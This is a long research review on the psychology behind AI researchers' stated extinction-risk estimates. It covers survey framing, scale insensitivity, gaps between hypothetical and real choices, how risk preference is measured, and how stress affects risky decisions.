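Some writers on AI risk say that researchers with worrying estimates seem calm because extinction seems remote to them, as it does to most people. A researcher might say in a survey that nobody should gamble with humanity's future, but at work think mainly about whether her code will run.

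The theory has done badly in large replications. In the original 1998 experiment, Liberman and Trope asked 32 people to imagine doing 19 everyday activities either tomorrow or next year. For each activity, participants chose between a concrete description and an abstract one. Locking a door, for example, could be described as "putting a key in the lock" or "securing the house". Those who imagined next year chose the abstract description more often, a large effect of 0.92 standard deviations.

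Calderon, Mac Giolla and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of Psychological Distance on Mental Abstraction*, repeated this with 2,941 people, who chose an average of 9.41 abstract descriptions for next year and 9.09 for tomorrow, a difference of 0.08 standard deviations. The experiment was part of a project in which 78 laboratories tested 11,775 people on all four kinds of distance. Physical distance made almost no difference. People described the actions of someone unlike themselves *less* abstractly, but that effect vanished once the researchers adjusted for the abstract descriptions sounding more flattering.

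The experiment on likelihood is the most relevant to extinction. Participants imagined helping a friend move house if the friend got a new job, and the chance of getting it was either 95% or 5%. Answers were only 0.03 standard deviations more abstract when the chance was 5%, which is indistinguishable from no effect.

Defenders of construal level theory object in *The Effect of Psychological Distance on Level of Construal* that many participants weren't paying attention, that some weren't native speakers of the language they were tested in, and that the experiments manipulated distance in confusing or weak ways. They also report a new replication that found an effect of time. Inattention probably isn't the explanation, because Calderon and colleagues got nearly the same estimates after removing the 17% of participants who failed a comprehension check. In *Empirical Audit of Construal Level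 Theory* (2025), another team repeated 20 randomly selected studies with larger samples, and 19 failed to replicate.

The 78 laboratories tested only whether distance makes people think more abstractly. They didn't test whether people give more weight to principle in distant choices and to feasibility in near ones, so this pattern could still be real, perhaps for a different reason. But construal-level theory is currently too poorly supported to explain why a researcher's survey answer differs from her conduct.

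### When the parts add up to more than the whole

*Support theory*, which Tversky and Koehler presented in *Support Theory* (1994), has done better. Its starting point is that people judge descriptions of events, so two descriptions of the same event can get different probabilities. Each description has some *support*, meaning roughly the strength of the evidence it brings to mind. The judged probability of A rather than B is

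P(A rather than B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B)),

where s is the support for each description. The theory's main assumption is that *unpacking* a description, by naming some of the cases it covers, generally increases its support. "Death from a traffic accident, drowning, electrocution or any other accident" seems likelier than "death from an accident", although the two mean the same thing.

Suppose that, for one researcher, "AI causes human extinction" has a support of 1 and "AI does not cause human extinction" has a support of 9, so she puts the risk at 1/10, or 10%. Then somebody asks her about extinction from AI "through loss of control, an engineered pandemic, a war or any other route". If the list doubles the support for extinction to 2, her answer rises to 2/11, or 18%, though she has learned nothing new about AI.

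Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues (1995), in *Probability Judgment in Medicine*, tested the theory on doctors. They described a 67-year-old man with a heart attack to 52 expert physicians in Tel Aviv, and each physician judged the probability of one of four outcomes. The average answers were:

- 14% for dying during this hospital stay
- 26% for surviving the stay but dying within a year
- 55% for living between one and ten years
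- 69% for living more than ten years

Exactly one of these outcomes must happen, so the probabilities should add up to 100%, but they added up to 164%. Each physician seems to have given too much weight to the outcome presented to him and too little to the ones not mentioned.

Asking people about an outcome isn't enough to inflate their estimate of its probability. When 149 medical students read the same case, half estimated the patient's chance of surviving in hospital and half the chance of dying there. The averages were 78% and 21%, which add up to 99%. By the same logic, asking researchers about "extinction" without naming any causes shouldn't inflate their estimates much, though listing the ways it could happen might.

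How a survey divides up the possible outcomes can also shift people's probability estimates toward an equal split. Ding and Feldman (2025) tested this on 603 Americans in *Revisiting partition priming in judgement under uncertainty*. They found the effect in several scenarios, though it was weaker than in the original study and didn't appear consistently in others. It could also influence answers to the five-outcome question from AI Impacts, since a respondent with no idea might give each outcome 20%. But the median for "extremely bad" was 5%, so most researchers evidently didn't do that.

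Unpacking can also affect what people recommend. Redelmeier and colleagues told 148 medical students about a woman with a fever and a headache. When the description mentioned only sinusitis as a possible diagnosis, 20% recommended a brain scan. When it also named four more serious conditions, 32% did. However, *From Confidence to Spillover Effects* (2026), a study of travel, found that unpacking raised people's estimates of carbon emissions but had no direct effect on whether they would switch from flying to the train.

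### Eight billion victims

*Insensitivity to scale* means that concern grows much more slowly than the number of victims, or doesn't grow at all. People who show it may worry hardly more about extinction than about a much smaller disaster.

In *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026) asked Americans how likely extinction would have to be this century before reducing the risk should be society's highest priority. The median answer was 20%, which amounts to 1.6 billion expected deaths. This is not an acceptance threshold, because someone can find a risk unacceptable without putting it above everything else.

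Another group first answered the same question about a risk that would kill everyone in a city of one million. Their median for extinction was then 9.5%, so the comparison made them take scale into account, but only slightly. Extinction would kill 8,000 times as many people, so someone who counted only expected deaths should put extinction first at a probability 8,000 times lower than for the city. Even if they put the city first only at 100%, they should put extinction first at 0.0125%.

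The lower figure also had no detectable effect on priorities. When asked to choose between reducing extinction risks and spending on matters such as healthcare and education, the two groups answered almost identically. In a separate sample, 63% agreed that reducing extinction risks should be the very highest priority when it was the only issue presented. But when others ranked it against seven more familiar issues, it came sixth on average, behind law and order and ahead of transport.

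Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, looked at a different question, which is whether people think extinction is *uniquely* bad. They adapted a thought experiment by the philosopher Derek Parfit, with three outcomes:

- A: no catastrophe
- B: a catastrophe that kills 80% of people
- C: a catastrophe that kills everyone

Most participants ranked A best and C worst. The researchers then asked those participants whether the difference between A and B was greater than the difference between B and C. Anyone who chose the second difference thought extinction was much worse than even a catastrophe that kills most of humanity. Other groups read altered versions of the outcomes. The table gives the share who found extinction uniquely bad:

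| Version | British public | US public | Oxford students | People devoted to reducing existential risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic question | 23% | 19% | 37% | 86% |
| Zebras die instead of humans | 44% | 35% | – | – |
| People become sterile instead of dying | 47% | 29% | – | – |
| Reminder to consider the long-term consequences | 50% | 39% | – | – |
| A very long and happy future if humanity survives | 77% | 67% | 77% | 95% |

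The majority's answer is correct if only the victims count, since going from A to B kills 6.4 billion people and going from B to C kills another 1.6 billion. The 23% figure therefore need not reflect insensitivity to scale. Most participants left out everyone who would never be born, and counting those people lowered Kent's limit by a factor of ten million.

Schubert and colleagues think sympathy for the victims draws attention away from the future. That would explain why more people found extinction uniquely bad when the victims were zebras or when people were made sterile rather than killed, although the sterility result in the US sample could be chance. If they are right, a vivid account of billions of deaths might make people care more about preventing a disaster, but see less difference between a disaster humanity survives and one it doesn't.

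The happy-future version adds facts about what humanity would lose, so a different answer is reasonable and not just a framing effect. The reminder is closer to a change of wording, though it also includes the point that humanity could recover from losing 80% of its people.

People who have made existential risk their main cause needed no reminder. Their moral view matches their stated priorities, but they may have adopted it after joining the cause. The sample was also only 71 people, recruited mainly through effective altruist channels, so it can't represent AI researchers.

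### Concrete messages about AI

In *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025), Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, who want the public to push for AI regulation, tested messages about AI risks on 1,063 people. Messages about jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise people, while messages about existential risk had the least in every demographic group.

They explain this partly by people's reluctance to think about death, and partly by the fact that nothing in ordinary life resembles an AI takeover. People also tend to judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. *Judged frequency of lethal events*, an older series of experiments by Slovic, Lichtenstein and colleagues, found that people exaggerate how often some causes of death occur, possibly because those causes are memorable or people hear about them so often. Newspapers can report a teenager's suicide after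 conversations with a chatbot, but they have no past human extinction to report.

This is useful advice for campaigners, but it doesn't show that concreteness caused the difference. Job loss and human extinction are different harms, and many people think job loss is far more likely. A proper test would describe the same harm in two ways. For example, one group could read about "extinction caused by AI" while another reads a detailed account of one way it could happen. Coleman and colleagues list a similar comparison, between extinction in general and extinction from a single cause, as future work.

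### Newcomers and experts at Harvard

The Harvard event whose audience gave such high estimates of AI risk is a little closer to a test with experts. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event at Harvard University* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compared 89 people's answers before and after the event. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), spoke for 13 minutes about why advanced AI could cause extinction. Greg Kestin, of Harvard's physics department, then put counterarguments to him for about 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions.

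The average estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%, but the change depended heavily on how much people said they already knew about the subject:

| Earlier familiarity with the arguments | People | Estimate rose | Estimate fell |
|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% |

Before the event, familiarity had no significant relationship with the estimates. This complicates the obvious explanation, that the experts had already heard the arguments. If the arguments persuade newcomers and the effect lasts, people who have heard them many times should have arrived with higher estimates than newcomers. Perhaps the effect of a talk wears off, or perhaps newcomers who choose to spend an evening on this subject are already unusually worried.

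Ten self-described experts are too few to settle this, and only two of them changed their answers. The event also had no control group, and people who have just heard a speaker argue that AI could kill everyone may feel pressure to agree, even in an anonymous poll. The event combined a persuasive speaker, new arguments and more detail, so we can't tell how much of the rise came from making the danger concrete.

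### Detail can push either way

Kestin and Soares suggest that the experts may have been better able to weigh the counterarguments, such as that language models trained on human writing will understand human values better than earlier kinds of AI would have. If so, detail lowered the experts' estimates by drawing their attention to a weak step in the argument.

Detail should lower an estimate if it shows that several things must all go wrong, and raise it if it reveals routes to extinction that the person had overlooked. Suppose a story about extinction needs five things to go wrong in turn, and each has a 60% chance if the earlier ones have happened. The story's probability is 0.6⁵, or about 8%, so someone who found it convincing as a whole and guessed 30% should lower her estimate. If there are instead five independent routes to extinction, each with a 5% chance, the chance that at least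 one leads to extinction is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%. Someone who had thought of only one route should raise her estimate.

Detail can also lead people to misjudge probability. In 13 experiments, Karmarkar and Kupor found that people judge an outcome less likely when they also see the smaller probabilities that make up its total, which they call the *Unlikelihood Effect*. *Who shows the Unlikelihood Effect* (Ingendahl, Woitzel and Alves, 2024) gives the example of a flea bite with a 58% chance of causing an infection. People judge infection less likely when they also read that 10% of people get it from one kind of flea, 8% from another, and so on, even though the total is still 58%. The small numbers seem to make the total feel smaller. The paper also examines another explanation, that people misread the figures.

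This looks like the opposite of what support theory predicts. The results may differ because the doctors read names of possible outcomes without any numbers, while the people reading about fleas saw a small probability beside each cause. A survey that described several routes to an AI catastrophe might therefore raise researchers' estimates, and one that gave a probability for each route might lower them.

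### Estimates that don't enter into decisions

All of this assumes that a researcher who writes "10%" has a belief that the wording then raises or lowers. In an online debate about why AI researchers with such estimates did so little about the risk, one participant doubted that many researchers have one. He suggested that they distrust long theoretical arguments without direct evidence, so they never consider extinction when deciding what to do, though they will still give a number when surveyed.

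He contrasted this with the early months of COVID-19, when many experts said there was no evidence that masks helped and didn't recommend them. Those experts had presumably considered that masks might work, but were too cautious to act on it. On his account, AI researchers don't yet treat extinction as a real possibility, so going back to work wouldn't contradict a risk estimate they don't really believe.

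The public's answers fit this fairly well. In another experiment by Coleman and colleagues, a short course on weighing probabilities against stakes cut the median estimate of extinction this century from 12% to 5%, but the priority people gave to preventing it didn't change. If their priorities had depended mainly on their estimates, they should have cared less. (The course could have persuaded them at the same time that the stakes were higher, but their answers about how likely extinction must be to come first barely moved either.)

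There is much less evidence about AI researchers. The AI Impacts medians have been fairly steady, but a group's median can stay the same while its members' answers change. Testing whether the estimates are stable beliefs would require asking the same researchers more than once and comparing their answers with their decisions. None of the experiments on concreteness asked scientists about the dangers of their own projects. The doctors judged imaginary patients, and the ten experts at Harvard judged AI in general.

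## Do stated choices and risk questionnaires predict behaviour?

Psychologists have compared answers with decisions by presenting the same moral choice to one group as a story and to another as a decision with real consequences. Nobody can test extinction this way, so most of these experiments use electric shocks or small sums of money.

### Money for a stranger's pain

FeldmanHall, Mobbs and colleagues (2012), in *What we say and what we do*, gave £20 to each of 20 participants in Cambridge. A stranger in another room was going to receive 20 electric shocks, and participants could spend up to £1 on each shock to weaken it. The full £1 stopped it altogether. They kept whatever they hadn't spent, multiplied by a random number between 1 and 10, so a selfish participant could go home with £200. Before starting, participants met the stranger and felt a mild shock themselves, and during the experiment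 they watched the stranger's hand react on video. (The stranger worked for the researchers, and the videos were old recordings.)

Another 26 people read a short description of the experiment and said they would keep £1.53 on average. The people making the real choice kept an average of £12.52, and every one of them kept something. FeldmanHall and colleagues had also asked 88 people to predict the result, and 74% expected people to keep less when the shocks were real.

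Some of this gap may come from how the two groups answered. Readers of the written version chose between spending their £20 to stop all the shocks and keeping it. The reported average and spread match what we would get if two of the 26 readers kept the whole £20 and the other 24 kept nothing. The real participants made 20 separate decisions and could compromise on each, and they spent an average of 37p per shock. Someone who would refuse to keep £20 if it meant a stranger was shocked might still keep about 60p on each decision.

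FeldmanHall and colleagues then tried three more detailed imaginary versions on new participants. One group read a longer description. Another worked through all 20 decisions on a computer. A third met the stranger, felt the sample shock and did everything else that participants in the real version had done, except that the money and the stranger's shocks were imaginary and there was no video. Participants kept more money with each step towards realism, and the third group did not differ detectably from the people making the real choice.

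The gap closed even though the third group's answers had no real consequences, which suggests that the short description failed mainly because it left things out. The evidence isn't strong, because with 15 people in the third group and 20 in the real one, the study could have missed a difference of about £3 in either direction.

More detail can make people less selfish. FeldmanHall also ran the experiment with participants in a brain scanner, and 96% of them gave shocks for cash, according to Science News' *Shocking experiment shows talk is cheap*. They kept £15.77 on average when they saw only the victim's hand, but £11.55 when they saw the face as well.

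A survey question about acceptable extinction risk is like the short description in that it mentions the harm but not the salary or the interesting work. Respondents also give a single answer, while a researcher at work makes many small decisions, none of which looks like a choice about extinction.

### Five mice or one

The Cambridge participants had to weigh a stranger's pain against their own gain. In *Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys*, Bostyn and colleagues (2018) studied a choice that involved no money. They adapted the *trolley problem*, a philosophers' puzzle in which a runaway trolley will kill five people unless somebody diverts it onto a track where it will kill one.

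At Ghent University in Belgium, 192 students came one at a time into a room with two cages, one holding five mice and the other holding one. An experimenter told each student that the five mice would get a very painful but nonlethal shock in 20 seconds unless the student pressed a button to send the shock to the single mouse. No mouse got a shock, but the students learned this only afterwards.

People were more willing to hurt one mouse to spare five when the choice seemed real. Of those who faced that choice, 16% let the five mice be hurt, compared with 34% of the 83 students who only imagined the situation.

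One or two weeks earlier, the 192 students had also rated how appropriate it would be to sacrifice someone for the greater good in ten imaginary dilemmas. Their ratings did not significantly predict who pressed the button. However, students who had rated such sacrifices as more appropriate reported less doubt and discomfort about their decision. Among the students who pressed the button, those with higher ratings also pressed it sooner.

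Bostyn's group concluded that hypothetical dilemmas have little predictive value for behaviour, but their data are too imprecise to support this. Each extra point on the five-point rating scale multiplied the odds of pressing the real button by 1.35 and the odds of choosing to press the imaginary one by 2.14, and only the larger effect was statistically significant. But the reported figures imply a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.7 to 2.7 for the real button, which includes 2.14. The ratings might therefore have predicted the real act just as well as the imaginary one. Only about 30 students did not press the real button, so there was little variation to predict.

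Critics compared the two effects directly and found no significant difference. In their reply, *Should Trolleys Be Scared of Mice?*, Bostyn and Roets (2019) accepted that the study was far too small for that comparison but still thought the link with real behaviour was probably weaker.

It is also unclear how real the choice felt, because many students seriously doubted, when they chose, that any mouse would get a shock. Afterwards, they put the chance that none would at 55% on average. Still, most had felt very uncomfortable, and excluding the most sceptical students didn't change the results.

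### Human volunteers

Bostyn's group later replaced the mice with people and gave real shocks. *Beyond Hypothetical Trolleys* (2025) reports two studies with 794 participants. Each participant faced three volunteers with electrodes on their wrists. Two would get a painful shock unless the participant walked up to the third and pressed a button on that person's shoulder.

This time, unlike in the experiment with mice, people's answers to imaginary dilemmas two weeks earlier did predict what they did. The paper calls the relationship moderate, while Bostyn, in *What a real-life ‘trolley problem’ reveals about morality*, calls it "only very modest". Under either description, hypothetical answers are of some use, but not much, in predicting what a person will do.

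Stated choices may predict behaviour even years later. In *Consequential Ethical Dilemmas*, Dickinson (2026) recruited 301 people who had answered imaginary trolley problems four or five years earlier and gave them new ones in which the trolley destroyed other participants' $1 bonuses. People who had always chosen the fewest deaths in the earlier study were 13 percentage points more likely to always destroy the fewest bonuses. Other kinds of choice showed weaker links, and losing a dollar is far less serious than a death.

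After watching the shocks, the human volunteers faced the same choice again, and about a third switched, mostly to spread the pain more evenly. Bostyn reports that people's first choice did not predict their second. Two-thirds could still repeat their choice by chance, because if about 80% of the group picks the same option in each round, about a third of people will switch even when the two choices are unrelated. Some participants explained that the pair at least had each other, or that they didn't want to overrule fate. The usual analysis of the trolley problem includes neither reason, and weighs only the number of victims against a rule about doing harm.

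### Which way does the gap run?

People sometimes accept more harm than they say they would and sometimes less, so we can't correct their answers by always adjusting them in the same direction. In Cambridge, participants allowed more pain when the choice was real. In Ghent, however, the real choice led to less pain overall, because more students diverted the shock to the single mouse.

Perhaps people in both experiments were more willing to cause harm than they would admit on paper, for money in one case and for the sake of four mice in the other. For the mouse experiment, Bostyn suggests instead, in the Association for Psychological Science's *People Make Different Moral Choices in Imagined Versus Real-Life Situations*, that the pressure to "do the right thing" is much greater in real life. His explanation doesn't fit the Cambridge experiment well, because all the participants took the money.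 We can't tell from either explanation whether a researcher's real decisions will be more or less dangerous than her survey answers.

Economists usually measure hypothetical bias by comparing what some people say they would pay for something with what others pay when the payment is real. In *A Meta-analysis of Hypothetical Bias in Stated Preference Valuation*, Murphy and colleagues (2005) combined 28 such studies and found a median ratio of stated to actual payments of 1.35. An earlier analysis by List and Gallet put the average at about three. If payments for safety follow the same pattern, people will buy less safety than they say they would, and so accept more risk than their answers suggest.

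But real stakes can also make people more cautious. In *Risk Aversion and Incentive Effects*, Holt and Laury (2002) offered people ten choices between two lotteries. The safer one paid $2.00 or $1.60, and the riskier one paid $3.85 or $0.10. The chance of winning the larger prize in each lottery rose from 10% in the first choice to 100% in the last. Someone who cares only about average winnings takes the safer lottery four times and then switches, while a more cautious person switches later. When Holt and Laury multiplied the prizes by 20, 50 or 90, people became much more cautious if the money was real, but their choices hardly changed if it was hypothetical.

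A researcher who says she would accept a 1% risk of extinction might accept more in practice if her work rewards her for continuing, or less if she were about to take a step she believed had a 1% chance of killing everyone. Survey designers have ways to reduce hypothetical bias, but they need to know whether respondents overstate or understate the risk they would accept before they can correct for it.

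When people say what is acceptable, they may not be predicting what they would do. *Discrepancies between Judgment and Choice of Action in Moral Dilemmas* reports an experiment in which 240 people judged whether an act was acceptable or said whether they would do it. Their relationship to the potential victim influenced what they said they would do more than what they judged acceptable. The number of people who would benefit influenced neither, which is another case of insensitivity to scale. So a person can sincerely hold a threshold for acceptable risk and still expect to act against it.

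### Can we call an expert risk-averse?

A measure of someone's general attitude to risk might predict behaviour better than their answers about one choice. People often describe scientists in such general terms, as cautious or as gamblers. Psychologists and economists call this attitude *risk preference* and measure it in three main ways.

*Propensity* measures ask people to rate themselves. *Frequency* measures ask how often they do risky things. *Behavioural* measures give them a task, such as choosing between lotteries or pumping up a simulated balloon that might burst. Bagaïni, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity*, of such measures, combined data on 358 of them from 579,114 people:

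| Type of measure | Example | Reliability | Average correlation with others of the same type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Propensity | "Are you generally a person who is willing to take risks?" | 0.61 | 0.41 |
| Frequency | Number of days with an alcoholic drink last week | 0.60 | 0.21 |
| Behavioural | Share of risky choices in a lottery task | 0.25 | 0.20 |

Reliability is the share of the differences between people's scores that isn't random error. At a reliability of 0.25, three-quarters of the differences between people's lottery scores are random error, so someone who looks cautious this month may look bold the next. Individual frequency measures vary widely around their average reliability, from 0.91 for smoking to 0.18 for ethical behaviour.

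Different types of risk measure are only weakly correlated, with an average correlation of about 0.1 or less. If scores on two measures are bell-shaped and have a correlation of 0.1, someone in the more cautious half on one measure has about a 53% chance of being in the more cautious half on the other, compared with 50% if the scores were unrelated.

Measurement noise explains only part of the weak correlation between self-ratings and lottery tasks. If both measured exactly the same thing, their reliabilities would still allow a correlation of about √(0.61 × 0.25), or 0.39. The observed correlation is about a quarter of that. Bagaïni and colleagues also found that reliability explained less than 1% of the variation in how well measures agreed. Whether two measures were of the same type and concerned the same area of life mattered much more.

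The measures may capture different things. A person can smoke because of addiction rather than a taste for danger, and someone without a car has few chances to drive recklessly. Lottery tasks also depend on how well people handle numbers. *The link between cognitive abilities and risk preference depends on measurement* reports that whether cleverer people appear more or less cautious varies with the measure, which matters especially when studying scientists.

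Combining many measures gives better evidence for a general trait. For *Risk preference shares the psychometric structure of major psychological traits*, Frey and colleagues (2017) gave 39 measures to 1,507 young adults in Basel and Berlin. Average correlations were again low, at 0.08 to 0.20 within types of measure and 0.03 to 0.13 between them, according to *Risk preference as an outcome of evolutionarily adaptive learning mechanisms*. But Frey's team found a general factor, R, that many of the measures partly reflected, much as mental tests partly reflect general intelligence.

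*Brain–Behavior Associations for Risk Taking Depend on the Measures Used* reports that the general factor, R, was very stable, with a reliability of 0.85 over six months. R accounted for 61% of the variance explained by the statistical model. Seven narrower factors, including health, financial, traffic and occupational risk, accounted for the rest. R came mainly from self-ratings and predicted some real activities, such as smoking, but it was only weakly related to the lottery tasks.

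"Risk-averse" can therefore be a fair description of a person if it is based on many questions, but it does not predict well how that person will act in a particular area. An AI researcher who never gambles and drives slowly might still have a high tolerance for risk at work. Nearly all of these measures also concern danger to people's own money, health or safety, which may differ from how they treat risks to others. A mountaineer who accepts a real chance of dying on a climb may be scrupulous about other people's lives, and a researcher's cautious pension plan does not show that they would be too.

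Lottery results are especially unsuitable for working out how much extinction risk someone would accept. Jones's models use risk aversion, γ, to calculate the highest acceptable risk, so in principle we could measure a researcher's γ and calculate her limit. In Holt and Laury's task, someone who chooses the safer lottery eight times out of ten has a γ of about 1 to 1.4, and someone who chooses it nine times has a γ above that, with no upper bound. When AI brings 10% growth, Jones's limit at a γ of 2 is a seventh of his limit at 1.01. One more cautious choice about a few dollars, in a test that is three-quarters noise, could therefore cut the researcher's calculated limit to a seventh.

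### Plans predict better than traits

People's stated intentions to do a particular thing predict their behaviour much better. In *Intention–Behavior Relations*, Sheeran (2002) combined ten earlier meta-analyses covering 422 studies and found an average correlation of 0.53 between what people intended to do and what they did. By the calculation used above, someone in the upper half for intention has about a 68% chance of being in the upper half for behaviour.

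When intentions and behaviour don't match, it is usually because people didn't do what they intended. Sheeran looked more closely at studies of health behaviour, such as exercise and cancer screening. Typically, 47% of the people who intended to act didn't do so, but only 7% of those who had no intention of acting did. This makes sense for anything that takes effort, since people rarely do such things without deciding to.

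Zhang and colleagues found that 31% of AI researchers said they would resign, or threaten to, over autonomous weapons. Resigning takes effort, and if it is like exercising, that figure is more likely to be too high than too low. The most trustworthy answers would also be those of the researchers who didn't mention resigning. Continuing to work, by contrast, happens by default, so a person can do it for years without ever forming an intention to.

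Correlations can't show that intentions cause behaviour, because a runner who intends to run next week may just be describing a habit. *Does Changing Behavioral Intentions Engender Behavior Change?* (Webb and Sheeran, 2006) therefore reviewed 47 experiments that had changed people's intentions. On average, intentions shifted by 0.66 standard deviations and behaviour by 0.36, so changing people's intentions does change what they do, but only by about half as much.

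Self-reports also make people's behaviour look more consistent with their intentions than it is. *Efficacy of the Theory of Planned Behaviour* (Armitage and Conner, 2001) reviewed 185 studies that predicted behaviour from people's intentions and their sense of control over their actions. Together, these two factors explained 31% of the variation in behaviour when people reported it themselves, and 21% when researchers observed it or used objective records.

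### Ethics professors at dinner

AI researchers' views on risk may guide their conduct more than ordinary people's do, because they are experts on the technology. The closest comparison may be ethics professors, who are experts on moral questions. In *The Moral Behavior of Ethics Professors*, Eric Schwitzgebel and Joshua Rust (2014) surveyed 198 ethics professors, 208 other philosophers and 167 professors from other departments. They asked all three groups for their views on moral issues such as eating meat, voting and giving to charity, and about their own behaviour.

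| | Ethics professors | Other philosophers | Other professors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Said regularly eating mammals is morally bad | 60% | 45% | 19% |
| Ate mammal meat at their last evening meal | 37% | 33% | 45% |

Ethics professors were about three times as likely as professors outside philosophy to condemn eating meat, but the difference between the two groups in eating meat at dinner was small enough to be due to chance.

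In these totals, a very large difference in opinion between groups went with, at most, a small difference in conduct. Across all the issues in the survey, ethics professors never behaved clearly better than both of the other groups. The totals don't prove that any ethics professor was a hypocrite, since 40% of them did not call eating meat bad, and the 37% who had just eaten meat could all have come from that group. Eating meat once also doesn't show that someone eats it regularly.

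Schwitzgebel and Rust compared some of professors' survey answers with their behaviour. *Ethicists' and Nonethicists' Responsiveness to Student E-mails* (2013) reports that at least 83% of each of three groups thought it was wrong not to consistently answer students' emails, and that most professors claimed to answer at least 95% of them. When the researchers sent professors three emails that seemed to come from students, each group answered only about 60%, though some messages may have ended up in spam folders. Professors who took a stricter view of the duty to reply also claimed to reply more often, especially if they taught ethics, so self-reports alone would have suggested that ethics professors live by their principles. But professors' views of the duty had almost no relationship with whether they answered the three emails.

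The link between opinion and conduct also varied by issue. Of the three groups, ethics professors showed the strongest link between views and behaviour on voting, and the weakest on giving to charity. Voting takes about an hour every few years, whereas people who take the duty to give more seriously have to give away more of their income.

Schönegger and Wagner (2019) repeated the study with 417 professors in German-speaking countries, and again ethics professors behaved no better than their colleagues on most issues. The exception was eating meat, which ethics professors judged more strictly and reported doing less.

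## What do stress and deadlines do to decisions about risk?

The professors who ate meat or ignored students' emails were under no special pressure. Researchers and engineers sometimes make risky decisions late at night, with a deadline the next morning and an impatient customer on the phone, but they answer surveys at a calm moment they choose. If pressure changes how much risk people take, their survey answers could be sincere and still predict their decisions poorly.

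"Pressure" can mean several things. *Acute stress* is the body's short-lived reaction to a threat, with a faster heartbeat and a surge of hormones. *Time pressure* is too little time to think or gather evidence. *Incentives* are what a person could gain or lose from a choice, such as a contract. These often occur together but may have different effects. Most of the laboratory evidence is about acute stress.

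### How to stress a student

Psychologists mainly induce stress with public speaking, mental arithmetic and cold water. Dreyer, Stephen and colleagues (2022), in *Risky Decision Making Under Stressful Conditions*, used all three on 40 students in Cape Town. Each student spent ten minutes preparing a speech about the circumstances of their own death, then gave it under a halogen lamp in front of a camera and two judges. The student then counted down from 2,043 in steps of 17 for five minutes, and the judges made them start again after any mistake. Finally, the student held an arm in near-freezing water for up to two minutes. A control group of 40 other students wrote about their day, read aloud from a magazine, counted up in fives and put an arm in warm water.

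The speech and the arithmetic come from the Trier Social Stress Test, a standard procedure. To check that it has worked, researchers measure the stress hormone cortisol in participants' saliva, which usually peaks about 20 minutes after the test ends. Parslow and Rose (2022) ran a group version in Amsterdam for *Stress and risk*, and only 53% of the stressed participants had a clear rise in cortisol, compared with 70–80% in earlier studies.

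The participants then do a task that measures risk-taking. Some researchers use lotteries like Holt and Laury's or the simulated balloon. Dreyer's team used the *Iowa Gambling Task*, in which people draw cards from four decks. Two decks pay large prizes but carry even larger losses, while the other two pay small prizes and make a profit over time. Participants learn this only by playing. Researchers count draws from the first two decks as risky, so the risky choices in this task are also the worse ones.

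### Small and inconsistent effects

In 2016 Starcke and Brand combined 32 experiments with 1,829 participants and found that stress made people take more risks on average. Dreyer and colleagues report that the effect was 0.26 standard deviations in tasks where taking risks was a losing strategy, but 0.01 in other tasks. They also report an effect of 0.19 for social and mental stressors, such as giving a speech, and 0.09 for physical ones, such as cold water. The smaller effect could be due to chance.

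Even the largest of these effects, 0.26 standard deviations, is small. It means that a randomly chosen stressed person takes more risk than a randomly chosen unstressed person about 57% of the time. It also may not reflect a greater appetite for risk. The effect was found only where taking risks is a mistake, which looks more like poorer learning or judgement. If stress made people bolder, they should also take more risks when the risks pay off.

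In lottery tasks, mistakes made under stress can make a cautious person seem bolder than she is. Suppose she prefers the safer lottery in 18 of 20 choices, but stress makes her pick the lottery she doesn't prefer 10% of the time. She will choose the safer lottery 16.4 times on average, even though her attitude to risk hasn't changed.

Parslow and Rose tried to separate attitudes to risk from mistakes. They gave 194 students, some of them under stress, 20 choices between pairs of lotteries, each decided by a coin toss. Within each of two lists, only the top prize in the riskier lottery changed, so anyone who accepted that lottery at one prize and refused it at a higher one had probably made a mistake. The stressed students chose the safer lottery 13.2 times on average and the others 12.7 times, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Stress didn't noticeably increase mistakes either.

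The study is fairly good evidence that stress doesn't greatly increase risk-taking. Based on the reported averages, stress probably didn't raise it by more than about 0.13 standard deviations, although the effect might have been larger if more participants had reacted to the test. The riskier lottery paid more on average in 13 of the 20 choices, so the result fits Starcke and Brand's finding that stress has almost no effect when taking risks isn't a losing strategy.

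Parslow and Rose also listed 16 similar studies. In at least one group or type of choice, eight had found more risk-taking under stress, six had found less, and 15 had found no significant effect. When researchers split their results by sex, cortisol response and type of lottery, a few of the comparisons will probably show an effect by chance.

Timing might explain some of the disagreement. In *Acute stress alters individual risk taking in a time-dependent manner*, participants said what chance of winning 20 Swiss francs they would need to give up a guaranteed 10 francs. Stressed participants accepted worse odds than the others did soon after the stress, but not later. However, *Making decisions immediately post-stress*, a brain-imaging study, reports fewer risky choices right after stress.

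Stress doesn't seem to make people impatient either. Forbes, Nitschke and colleagues (2024), in *No effects of acute stress on monetary delay discounting*, combined experiments in which people chose between a small sum now and a larger one later, and found no effect of stress on those choices. This counts against the plausible idea that stress leads researchers to take the immediate reward of finishing a project and neglect the later danger.

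### Eight days of cortisol

Stress on a research project can last for months, and might affect people differently from a single stressful afternoon. John Coates and his colleagues found that the cortisol levels of traders in the City of London rose by 68% over eight days as markets became more volatile. In *Cortisol shifts financial risk preferences* (2014), Kandasamy, Hardy and colleagues reproduced that rise with pills. Some of their 36 volunteers took only placebos, while the rest took hydrocortisone, the pharmaceutical form of cortisol, for eight days and a placebo at another time. Neither the volunteers nor the researchers knew who was taking what.

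After eight days of hydrocortisone, the volunteers were more cautious. The researchers used their lottery choices to work out how much certain money would be as attractive as a coin toss for £100 or nothing. It was £25 on the placebo and £14 on hydrocortisone. (On the placebo, people valued money roughly by its square root. The square root of 25 is 5, half the square root of 100, so a certain £25 was worth as much to them as half a chance of £100.)

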